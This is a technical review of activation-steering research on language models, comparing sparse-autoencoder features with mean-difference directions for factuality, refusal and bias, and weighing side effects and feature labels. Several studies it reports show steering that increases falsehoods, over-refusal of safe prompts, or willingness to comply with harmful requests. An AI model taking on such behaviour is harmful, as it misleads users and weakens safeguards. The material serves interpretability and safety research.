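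This method starts from one chosen feature and doesn't use contrastive examples to build the vector. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine it with a mean difference. They encode positive and negative examples and take the difference between their average feature activations. They then delete features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and those that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. They keep the one to eight remaining features that rise most, and use Chalnev and colleagues' function to find a vector that should raise those features in the same proportions.

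Both papers steered base Gemma 2 models to continue the words "I think" towards nine targets: anger, Christian evangelism, conspiracy theories, French, London, love, praise, wanting to die and weddings. A language model scored each text from 0 to 1 for the target and for coherence, and the final score is the product of the two. These are Soo and colleagues' averages:

| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
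|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

In the smaller model, the combined method outperformed the mean difference on all nine targets, by a wide margin on average. In the larger model, the mean difference did better on four of the nine. The combined method still had the higher average, but about a quarter of its lead came from London, a target on which the mean difference hardly worked.

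Conspiracy theories are the closest of these targets to factuality, although success again means the model writes more falsehoods. On this target, the combined method barely improved on the mean difference in the smaller model (0.373 against 0.352) and scored slightly lower in the larger one (0.413 against 0.420). Soo and colleagues leave hallucination to future work.

The conspiracy examples also show how rough the contrastive data were. The positive set had ten sentences on topics such as secret cabals and lizard people, while the negative set included "Let's play secret santa" and a complaint about a phone battery. Filtering didn't remove every confound, since the fifth-largest feature left in the 9B model's vector was described as "occurrences of the word 'the'".

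### When a filter should help, and when it should hurt

With few examples, a mean difference includes chance differences in features unrelated to the target. Suppose truth raises five features by 2 each, and another 1,000 features vary with a standard deviation of 1 but have the same expected value on both sides. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the signal is 5 × 2² = 20. With N independent examples per side, each irrelevant feature adds an expected 2/N of squared noise, for a total of 2,000/N. The cosine between the mean difference and the true signal is then about √(20 / (20 + 2,000/N)).

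Matching the examples reduces the noise. If the irrelevant features have a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, the noise falls to a tenth:

| Examples per side | Cosine, unmatched | Cosine, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A filter that kept only the five truth features would bring the cosine close to 1 in every row. It would help most with ten unmatched examples and hardly at all with a thousand matched pairs. But we would have to identify those features from the same noisy data. With 50 unmatched examples, the largest chance difference among the 1,000 irrelevant features would be about 0.7, so ranking features by the size of their difference would easily identify truth features that differ by 2. If the truth features differed by only 0.5, some irrelevant features would rank above them.

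Filtering sparse autoencoder features by accurate descriptions of what they represent could remove a confound such as formality from a mean-difference direction. Adding more examples doesn't remove it, and neither does ranking the features by how well they separate the two sets of examples.

Filtering does harm when part of the signal lies in the reconstruction error. Suppose the true signal has two perpendicular components, 3 along the dictionary features and 4 in the reconstruction error. A vector rebuilt from the features alone has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the signal, even if the selection is perfect. Feature Guided Activation Additions start from such a selection, so they can recover the missing part only if that part has the predicted effects. Zhao and colleagues add the error back, but with m = 10 the feature part grows to 30 while the error part stays at 4, and the cosine is still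 only 0.70. Kharlapenko and colleagues, as cited by Mayne and colleagues, found that vectors rebuilt by an SAE did much worse at tasks such as translating English into Spanish, and attributed this to reconstruction error.

Filtering features by their descriptions can also discard the signal if the descriptions are poor. For example, GPT-4o-mini judged a feature described as "mentions of legal accuracy and reliability in criminal analysis" to be unrelated to hallucination. That feature may well be irrelevant, but one that tracked reliability more generally could have received the same description.

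### Filtering or better pairs?

Better-matched pairs correct many of the same faults without an SAE, and they keep the part of the direction that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A language model can write these pairs cheaply. Filtering has a clearer advantage when nobody can construct a matched pair. For example, a researcher comparing familiar and unfamiliar names can't use the same name for both, and famous names will differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as the subjects they are associated with.

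None of these studies tests filtering against better pairs, and there seems to be no published comparison elsewhere. Wang and colleagues come closest, varying the number of pairs for sycophancy. Their refined vector built from 10 pairs matched a plain mean difference built from 1,000. For the same number of pairs, its lead over the mean difference was about the same at 10, 50 and 1,000. If the method worked mainly by removing chance differences, that lead should have shrunk as the data grew, so the method was probably correcting something that more pairs of the same kind don't fix. The features it added from outside the data are one possible explanation for the lead.

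The two methods may also have used different data formats. Panickssery and colleagues put the answer letter in the model's reply, whereas Wang and colleagues put it in the user's message and report that this greatly improved steering. Wang and colleagues label the first format "CAA" and the second with the name of their own method, but they don't clearly state which one they used for the mean-difference baseline. If they used the first, part of the apparent gain from the SAE came from better contrastive data.

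Testing this would require four vectors built from the same number of examples, one for each combination of loosely or closely matched pairs, with or without the filter. Herbster and colleagues' honesty results suggest that carefully matching the pairs can matter a great deal. If the filter helped only with loosely matched pairs, a researcher who could write closely matched ones wouldn't need it.

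## Which method does less damage to the model's other behaviour?

Experiments give little support to the usual argument for steering with a single SAE feature, which is that it changes only one thing, while a mean-difference direction changes everything that differed between the two sets of examples. Amplifying one feature has made a model lose much of its accuracy on unrelated exams, and mean-difference directions meant to reduce hallucination have shifted models' political answers. No published study seems to compare the two methods' side effects at an equal gain in factuality.

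Goyal and Daumé split specificity into three questions: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves related behaviours, and whether it still preserves those related behaviours on unfamiliar inputs. For a vector meant to reduce made-up facts, related behaviours might include refusing dangerous requests and staying faithful to a supplied document. They note that evaluations of related behaviours are especially scarce.

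### Three sources of damage

One source of damage with both methods is the length of the steering vector, whatever concept it represents. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and r times as long, the original content keeps 1/√(1 + r²) of its strength. That is 89% for a vector half as long as the activation, 71% for one of equal length and 45% for one twice as long.

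The vector may also contain concepts other than the target. If the effect on truthfulness depends only on how far the activation moves along a truth direction, a vector at an angle θ to that direction must be 1/cos θ times as long as a pure truth vector to have the same effect. It also moves the activation perpendicular to the truth direction, by tan θ times the distance it moves along it.

In the earlier examples, the mean difference contaminated by formality had a cosine of 0.55 with truth, and the geography feature had a cosine of 0.58. To move the activation 10 units along truth, the mean difference must have a length of 18, which also adds 15 units of formality. The geography feature must have a length of 17.3 and moves only geography, whereas a pure truth vector would move geography, arithmetic and vocabulary by 5.8 each. A feature that covers only part of the target therefore does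 not necessarily do less damage than a contaminated mean difference, because the operator has to use more of it.

SAE steering can also cause damage that mean-difference steering cannot, by replacing the model's activation with an imperfect reconstruction. This damage affects every token, even at a steering strength of zero, unless the operator adds the reconstruction error back or only adds the feature's decoder direction to the original activation.

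Two controls help separate these sources of damage. Adding a random vector of the same length gives a rough estimate of the damage from size, though later layers may respond less to random directions than to ones the model uses. Passing activations through the autoencoder without steering isolates the damage from reconstruction.

### Matching the effect instead of the strength

At equal strength, the vector with less effect on the target will often look safer. In these invented results, the gain is in points on a truthfulness test and the loss is in points on an unrelated exam:

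| Strength | Mean difference, gain | Mean difference, loss | SAE feature, gain | SAE feature, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

For a gain of 8 points in factual accuracy, the mean difference loses 3 points on other behaviour and the SAE feature loses 7, even though the feature does less damage at every steering strength. A fair comparison runs both methods at several strengths, plots loss against gain, and compares the curves at the same gain. Dividing gain by loss would favour the method steered more weakly, since the ratio for the mean difference falls from 4 at the lowest strength to 1.3 at the highest.

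*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* plots a curve of this kind for its method of making a model ask particular types of question. For five of the seven types, the questions matched the requested type better as strength increased, while fluency and format stayed good. Fluency and format deteriorated at high strengths. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers models that control robots, tests SAE vectors over a wider range of strengths than mean differences. It explains that a vector built from a few decoder directions may need a different magnitude.

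Soo and colleagues compared the side effects of both methods, but with vectors of equal length. In Gemma 2 2B, they measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary web text. At strengths up to 40, a single feature's decoder direction raised perplexity the most, while the mean difference kept it closer to the unsteered model's level. Above 40, damage increased with all the methods. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply between strengths of 50 and 150 and then approached zero. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

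The threshold was similar for every method, which suggests that vector size caused much of the damage at high strengths. At the useful low strengths, the single feature did worse, contrary to the claim that it is more specific. It also had a lower average steering score than the mean difference in this model, so comparing them at equal effect probably wouldn't reverse the result.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

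*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, reports a clear early case of damage. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more unsafe requests. They recorded which features were active while the model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that most reliably increased refusals when amplified, and clamped its activation at 10 or 12.

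They compared this with a system prompt about safety and with attention steering, which makes selected attention heads focus on that prompt. The first two rows show refusals on a set of prompts called WildGuard, and the others show accuracy:

| | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% | 91.6% |
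| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% | 56.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 56.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% | 69.1% |

Steering achieved its aim, but at the higher setting the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the loss came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose the letter C far more often than any other. Reconstruction error can't be the cause, because the researchers added it back. The remaining possible causes are the size of the change and any other concepts in the feature's direction.

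Amplifying a feature for a topic unrelated to the question can also make a model less factual. When the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, some scores fell even further than they had with the refusal feature. In one answer, the steered model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had similar side effects. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, but MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and TruthfulQA from 68.7% to 64.6%.

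The study didn't test a mean-difference direction, but its results include a comparison of two other methods at nearly equal effect. Attention steering and clamping the SAE feature at 10 both made the model refuse about 91% of unsafe prompts, with similar losses on MMLU and GSM8K. Clamping the feature did more harm on TruthfulQA, while attention steering made the model refuse more safe prompts. SAE steering is evidently not the only method that causes losses of this size.

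### Side effects at moderate strength

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for steering strengths that would avoid such losses. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, using nine strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range for all 29 features. Results on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, were similar. As in the experiment by Soo and colleagues, unrelated features had a similar limit, which suggests that the damage depends more on the size of the steering change than on the feature's subject. The limit is approximate because only nine strengths were tested.

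Even within that range, steering affected behaviour not covered by the features' labels. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. A test of general knowledge would not reveal these changes.

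Some broad effects were desirable. Two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, with at most a slight loss of accuracy. Anthropic did not compare features with directions from labelled examples. In preliminary tests, prompting was about as specific as feature steering. Anthropic applied steering to the user's question as well as the model's reply, which may have added to the side effects.

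A lower bias score doesn't show that steering removed the behaviour it targeted. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, a difference that was not visible in aggregate scores.

### Can an operator predict the damage?

If some features cause fewer side effects than others, an operator could try to identify them before steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this with 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of a text, at a strength of 1, and recorded how the model's output scores and a later layer's SAE features changed.

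Duan measured stability as the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect on the output in each text and its average effect. A score near 1 means steering changes the output along nearly the same line across texts. Collateral is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the output.

The predictors can be computed without steering the model. One is crowding, which measures how similar a feature's decoder direction is to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Another is the feature's direct effect on the output scores, ignoring the layers in between. Others include the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors and how often it is active together with other features.

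The best predictor of side effects varied by model. In GPT-2 small, crowding had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features that changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the direct output effect best predicted that number, with a correlation of 0.46. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest single correlation was 0.35, between encoder vector length and stability.

Combining the predictors worked better, as the second column below shows. For the other columns, Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness and tested the top and bottom groups on new texts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference before correction for multiple tests:

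| Model | Correlation with later features changed | Stability, clean and messy groups | Collateral, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.610 and 0.538* | 3.49 and 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.61 | 0.879 and 0.803* | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281* |

In Llama, the clean group caused 26% less collateral damage for an effect of the same size, which could be useful, but in Gemma the reduction was only 4%. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the predictions still beat simple baselines, but choosing features with them became less reliable.

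Low collateral doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. The measure also counts changes in later features that should occur if steering works. Dividing by the size of the output change partly adjusts for differences in effect size, but a large change may not be the intended one. Duan also didn't test whether the clean features preserved exam accuracy, or whether the predictions hold at the much higher steering strengths that operators often use.

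This may also conflict with the advice to choose features by output score. Features with high output scores strongly promote particular tokens, and in Llama, features with large direct effects on the output also changed a larger number of later features, possibly just because their overall effects were larger. It would be informative to apply the same predictors to a mean-difference direction and compare it with sparse autoencoder features at equal effect.

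### What mean-difference directions disturb

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on mean differences. The study steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured the effects on other behaviours, using 18 datasets in all. Three of its five methods use a mean difference. DIM removes the direction from activations throughout the model. ACE works at one layer and sets the component along the direction to its average for the negative examples. CAA adds the mean-difference vector at one layer.

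For each target dataset, they measured the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved,

(steered score − original score) / (1 − original score),

and averaged the results. A rise from 60% to 70% therefore counts as 25%. The side effects, which they call entanglement, are the root-mean-square change in the scores for other behaviours. If one of four other scores changes by 10 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 5 points. Squaring the changes means that improvements count as much as losses.

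These are the ratios of improvement to entanglement for steering against hallucination:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

A negative ratio means that hallucination got worse. For removing refusals, ACE and DIM had ratios between 4.6 and 9.7, so mean differences can be quite efficient, but they were much less efficient for hallucination. These ratios have the same weakness as the invented ratio above, because each method was tested at its own best setting rather than at settings that gave equal improvement.

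Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, but steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. In Llama, CAA reduced one kind of hallucination, unsupported claims, but increased another, contradictions of the supplied context.

The researchers also tried applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target cases. This often reduced side effects but didn't eliminate them. When they edited Llama this way to stop it from contradicting its context, it became more willing to comply with harmful requests, agreed more often with toxic statements about social groups, and did worse on moral questions.

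The small effect on reasoning doesn't show that mean differences do less damage than the refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. O'Brien and colleagues report large losses at settings that might have failed such a filter. SteeringSafety includes no SAE method, so a direct comparison would require testing SAE features with the same filter and benchmarks.

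### Both methods on the same tasks

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, tested SAE features and a mean difference on the same tasks. For each task, they looked for SAE features that were more active when the model answered correctly, took the best one from each layer, and added their decoder directions as the model wrote. They adapted the mean-difference method to use activations from the generated text as well. The scores for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

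| Test | Unsteered | SAE features | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2% | 55.5% | 55.1% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6% | 73.8% | 43.1% |
| XSTest (telling safe from unsafe requests) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 73.0% |

The mean-difference results varied widely between runs on the two safety tests, with standard deviations of 29 and 17.5 points. But each vector was built for the test in its row, so the table shows how well the methods changed the behaviour they targeted, not how they affected other behaviour.

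The SAE features and the mean difference improved MMLU accuracy by nearly the same amount, so their side effects could have been compared fairly. Cho and colleagues define a suitable measure, the share of changed answers that become wrong, but they use it to compare their features with fine-tuning rather than with the mean difference, which would have been more useful here. On MMLU the share was 21% for the features and 41% for fine-tuning, with almost the same final accuracy. If every change was from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the features corrected about 4.5 answers in 100 and made 1.2 wrong, while fine-tuning corrected about 11.6 and made 8.1 wrong.

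The MMLU and SimpleQA results don't allow a comparison of the two methods' side effects at equal factuality. The features chosen for multiple-choice tests mostly concern structured output, so the MMLU gain may come from handling the format better. Neither method improved the score on SimpleQA, which requires the model to recall facts, so there was no gain at which to compare them.

The TruthfulQA experiment by He, Wang and colleagues is closer to the subject of this report. Their SAE method produced more truthful answers and fewer grammar errors than the mean difference, but they report only one steering strength for each method. The mean difference improved truthfulness so little that a weaker version might have scored about the same with fewer errors.

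## What does a readable feature label add?

The main argument left for steering with SAE features is that each feature comes with a written description, so an operator can say what they changed, while a mean-difference direction is only a list of numbers. These descriptions predict fairly well when a feature will be active, but they predict poorly what the model will do when someone turns the feature up. They are more useful for checking data and suggesting what to test, neither of which requires steering with the SAE.

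### How researchers make and score labels

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. To score the label, they give a language model the label and some new texts, and ask it which texts will activate the feature. The score is usually the share of correct predictions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored every feature of two SAEs this way, using 100 texts that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72; random guessing would score 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

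The labeling procedure uses only the feature's activation, which the encoder computes. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction, and the procedure doesn't test the effect of adding it. A feature can be active on one thing and promote another, like the feature in Gemma that was active on months and made the model write the digits of years. Operators also often steer at strengths well above a feature's normal activation, where a label that correctly describes its ordinary role may not apply.

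### Turning up a disclaimer feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength, and so miss much of what the feature does. Their grid varies the strength and compares a single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the activation by a similar amount. They tested small chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

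One Qwen feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because its top texts included statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers steered with it while asking the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. Each column below covers 96 answers, and a strength of 500 is about a third of the average length of the activations in the prompt:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
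|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers free of heavy repetition | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

Turning up the disclaimer feature made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the answers began to read like a philosopher's, with the model described in the first person as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But most of these answers were also highly repetitive, so the change of style is hard to separate from the general decline in the quality of the text.

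A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, as expected from the label. The share of answers written as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, an effect not covered by the label, which was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The text remained as varied as it was without steering. Because every answer used "we", about 61% contained both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer.

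These disclaimers are about being an AI, not about missing facts. Still, an operator who wanted a more cautious model might well pick a feature with such a label, and turning it up in Qwen would have had the opposite effect.

The study does not estimate how often labels fail like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 12,000 generated answers to screen 50 Qwen features automatically for any whose characteristic words became rarer under steering while the text stayed coherent. The screen flagged one, but its steered answers turned out to be strings of words and commas. The other labels could still be wrong. The disclaimer feature itself didn't meet the screen's criteria because its characteristic words became more common, and at the strengths that changed Qwen's style, the text was usually too repetitive to judge.

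Labels for single features can also fail to predict what happens when an operator changes several at once. The researchers suppressed three Qwen features whose labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at the same strength left unrelated tasks intact. With all three suppressed, the model wrote some tomato soup recipes that kept the usual layout but were filled with invented codes, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Such placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about as much. It appeared in none of 360 answers when the researchers suppressed other sets of three features, although those sets caused more repetition. An operator reading the three labels would have had no reason to check recipes for errors. Methods that steer with dozens or hundreds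 of features could have the same problem on a larger scale.

One remedy is to label a feature by what it makes the model write. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave twelve steered answers from the Qwen feature to two language-model labellers without telling them the answers were steered. Both described a philosophical framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". Two other labellers, who saw the feature's top texts instead, described introspection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. The description based on steered answers is closer to what steering did, but the comparison isn't quite fair because those answers included recipes and car repairs, while the top texts all came from introspective questions. Only the first pair of labellers could have noticed that the framing spread to other topics.

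### Why one feature can have many effects

The decoder direction is the same every time an operator uses it, but later layers process the change differently depending on the rest of the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B. They took a feature that was active in many prompts, removed it from the SAE's reconstruction, and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed relative to the same reconstruction with the feature left in. Using this baseline kept reconstruction error from affecting the result. They then averaged the cosine between the changes in different prompts, which is close to 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect on the output.

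Many of the features came from a factual task, naming the country a city is in. A selection method chose them because they were useful for changing the model's answer about the country without changing its other answers, such as the language. Hoang and colleagues tested three types of SAE and kept the features that had a measurable effect in at least eight prompts. For the three types, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 of these features changed the output in one consistent direction. Another 14 to 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions. For most of the rest, they found no simple pattern.

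Such features can still greatly affect accuracy. In a task where the model had to find a label given earlier in the prompt, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. But among the 239 features selected for copying, rule-following and translation tasks, only three had a consistent effect on the output. This makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote a different word each time.

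The same reasoning limits what we can conclude about factuality. The right answer changes with the question, so a feature that helped a model answer correctly would also fail a test for a single output direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an operator can't predict from a label like "France" which words will become more likely, but weaker evidence that steering with the feature is useless. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their normal strength, and steering strongly with a feature might have more uniform effects. They didn't test mean-difference directions, whose effects pass through the same later layers and may be just as inconsistent.

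### Do more readable dictionaries steer better?

If readable features are easier to steer with, SAEs with better labels should score higher on steering tests. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs, trained on three models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. It compared the SAEs' ranking by average label score with their ranking by average AxBench steering score, which was computed over 100 features from each SAE.

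The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between label quality and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

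A wrong description lowers a feature's AxBench score however well the feature steers, so readability and AxBench scores would be somewhat linked even if readability did nothing for steering. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the best-labelled features within one SAE steer best.

The researchers report that the correlation disappeared, falling to −0.069, after they selected the features with the largest effect on the model's confidence. But this second figure compares readability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. For example, if selection raises one SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less readable SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2, both improve by 100%. Readability doesn't predict the percentage gain in this case, even though the more readable SAE steers twice as well before and after selection. The result shows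 that more readable SAEs don't get a larger percentage improvement from feature selection, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract.

### Can an SAE explain a mean-difference direction?

An operator could also steer with a mean difference and use the SAE only to interpret it. The obvious way is to pass the vector through the encoder and look up the labels of the active features. In an early attempt on GPT-2 XL, cited by Mayne and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues found some features that seemed relevant to the steered behaviour and others that didn't. Removing the irrelevant ones sometimes improved steering.

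Mayne and colleagues argue that the resulting list is misleading, partly because a difference of averages is unlike the encoder's training data. As a result, the encoder's bias terms make some features look strongly active whatever the vector represents.

The second is that the encoder can't output negative numbers, but a mean difference usually lowers many features. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for rumours, with direction (1, 0), and one for legal citations, with direction (−0.82, 0.57). Their cosine is −0.82, the same as for the real pair mentioned earlier. The rumour feature has an activation of 10 on every false statement and 0 on every true one, and the legal feature is never active. The mean difference, true minus false, is then (−10, 0).

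For simplicity, let the encoder take the dot product with each direction, with no bias, and set negative results to zero:

| Feature | Dot product with the mean difference | Encoder output | Actual difference in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Legal citations | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |

Someone reading the encoder's output would conclude that the vector adds legal citations and has nothing to do with rumours. Decoding that output gives about (−6.7, 4.7) rather than the original vector.

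The last column comes from encoding the true and false examples separately and then subtracting. Mayne and colleagues left testing this remedy to future work, and suggested checking whether the vector rebuilt from those differences still steers like the original. Even then, the explanation leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. It may also not be the only reasonable explanation, because the vector moves the activation towards legal citations as well as away from rumours, and the later layers could respond to either.

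### Another training run gives different features

The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, and counted it as shared if the pair's encoder vectors and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even when nine Pythia SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

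A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Shared features had better labels on average, but one unshared feature had a clear description (abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations) and a score of 0.865. Its nearest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Label scores did not follow this trend, and in several settings they were better with less data. Choosing unusually varied activations for training improved label scores in 79% of comparisons, but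 random sampling generally gave better reconstructions. The partly random dictionaries described earlier also had label scores close to those of fully trained ones, so a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary represents the model faithfully.

The instability may be less serious than it looks from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that different SAEs cover similar spaces overall, and Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. On this view, SAEs from two training runs mostly represent the same space with different axes.

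The choice of axes matters, though, to someone looking for a single truth feature. Suppose the mean difference between true and false statements is (2, 2). One autoencoder training run learns features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which has a cosine of 0.71 with the mean difference. Another learns features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the first points in the same direction as the mean difference. Both pairs of features span the same plane, but only the second seems to contain a truth feature. The mean difference doesn't depend on which features a run learns, so anyone who recomputes it from the same activations gets the same vector.

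### Where labels are useful

Labels have the clearest advantage in discovery, because researchers can compute a mean difference only for a concept they have already thought of. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. A wrong label also does less harm in discovery, where it wastes some of a researcher's time, than in steering, where acting on it changes the model's answers in a way the operator didn't intend.

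There is some evidence that readable features are useful for studying factuality. Ferrando and colleagues read the texts that activated their error-predicting feature and saw that it might represent uncertainty, which a probe's weights would not have revealed so directly. They still needed answers labelled as right or wrong to find the feature, so the discovery depended on a starting hypothesis.

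Labels can also reveal confounds in contrastive data. In the earlier example, where the true statements were also more formal, formality would top the list of features that differed most. The researcher could then rewrite the examples in one style and compute a new mean difference. Real lists are harder to interpret. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' hallucination data, nearly all the listed features had labels unrelated to hallucination, which suggests that either the examples were poorly matched or the labels were poor. Nobody seems to have used such a list to rewrite the examples and then measured whether steering with the new mean difference reduced false answers.

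Labels can help an auditor suspect a problem with an intervention, but they are less useful for confirming it or ruling it out. The labels on Cho and colleagues' exam features gave a reason to doubt that the model's knowledge had improved. But researchers had to examine the model's answers to find that Anthropic's "gender bias awareness" feature also increased age bias, and that Xie's reasoning feature mostly changed the opening word.

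An SAE can help with that kind of testing too. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes an SAE trained on representations of words in context, together with the probabilities that language models assign to those words, to find specific kinds of text on which two models perform differently. Using this method to compare a model with and without steering might show that a vector improves answers about capital cities but worsens answers about dates. The method would work equally well for a vector from an SAE or from a mean difference.
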